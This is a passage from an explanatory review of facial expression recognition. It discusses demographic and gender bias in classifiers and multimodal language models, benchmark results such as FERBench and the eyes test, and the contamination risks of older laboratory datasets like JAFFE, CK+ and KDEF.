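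Separate models also require a way to choose the right one. Suppose a general model is 72% accurate on two groups, while each specialised model is 80% accurate on its own group and 60% on the other. If a program picks the right model a share g of the time, the overall accuracy is 80g + 60(1 − g) percent, which exceeds 72% only when g is above 0.6. A program that picked correctly 68% of the time would be less than two points more accurate than the general model, and it would have to classify everyone by race.

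### Multimodal language models

General-purpose multimodal models might make some of this work unnecessary because they are trained on very varied pictures, but size alone has not helped much. In FERBench, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 20 such models, the versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored 53.8%, 48.7% and 54.7%. InternVL3 scored 60.6% with 8 billion parameters and 57.8% with 78 billion.

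The same model can score very differently on different tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 22.9% on FERBench, with an F1 score of only 1.4% for happy faces. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025), it scored 90% on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people choose the word that best describes the mental state in a photograph of someone's eyes. The average person scored 71%. A model that does so well on this test can presumably recognise a smile, so its low FERBench score may be due more to how it handled small, blurry pictures or requests to judge a stranger's face. OpenAI may also have trained it on the eyes test, since the questions and answers are widely available.

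GPT-4o scored 83% on a version of the eyes test with people of several races. This doesn't establish a racial gap, because that version and the original have different questions and fewer than 40 pictures each. The researchers ran the model 100 times on each test, which measures its consistency but doesn't increase the number of faces tested.

Tests on related tasks give some idea of the gaps to expect. *Face-Human-Bench* (2025) tested whether three multimodal models could match pictures of the same person. All three did best on Caucasian faces, with 71% to 77% correct, and worst on African faces, with 61% to 68%. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models that also accept audio and video, on tasks such as estimating age and verifying identity. Differences between groups were generally smaller for pictures and video than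 for audio. Neither result shows how well the models read expressions, since a model could confuse two people's identities and still read both their smiles correctly.

FERBench reports accuracy by dataset and by expression, and neither breakdown can show a gap between demographic groups. Its images include RAF-DB's test set, which has labels for race, sex and age, so an auditor could score the 20 models separately on each group, though the smallest groups would have too few faces for a precise result.

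*Reading Smiles* (2025) compared how accurately multimodal models, without any special training, labeled facial expressions in pictures with and without visible teeth. A model that relied on visible teeth to recognize happiness would miss more smiles in cultures where people usually smile with their mouths closed.

Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, took 1,000 written descriptions of people in photographs, swapped words such as "man" and "woman", and asked six language models which of 26 emotions the person felt. The models never saw a face, so the study tests for stereotypes attached to words. The evidence of bias in its main comparison is weak. Of 155 statistical tests, one for nearly every combination of model and emotion, four showed a significant difference between men and women, while chance alone would produce about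 eight. However, the tests treated the two captions in each pair as unrelated, which makes real differences harder to detect.

Herbert and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in one model. They concluded that instructions such as telling it to disregard gender were not enough, and that the model needed further training on pairs of captions in which the gender was swapped but the emotion labels stayed the same. This is the text equivalent of training on altered photographs.

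### Do the laboratory sets still serve as tests?

Researchers still test classifiers on JAFFE, CK+ and KDEF, but they use them less often to rank the largest models. FERBench uses four in-the-wild datasets and none of these three. Chen and colleagues' benchmark includes JAFFE and CK+, and Gaya-Morey and colleagues' 2025 comparison of 24 datasets includes all three.

Researchers still use JAFFE partly because its subjects are known to be Japanese, so they can test a classifier on Japanese faces without relying on a program to guess race. But its ten subjects, all women, are too few to confirm a small improvement, and adapting a network to all 213 pictures leaves no new faces to test it on.

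All three sets are also doubtful tests for models trained on large internet collections, because developers may have accidentally included the pictures in the training data. The risk is especially high for JAFFE, since its faces have spread through news sites and social media and its file names contain the labels. FERBench uses only the official test portions of its datasets to avoid leakage, but this does not help if a model's developers collected the same pictures from the web. New photographs of people who have agreed to this use would avoid the problem, as long as the testers kept them offline.
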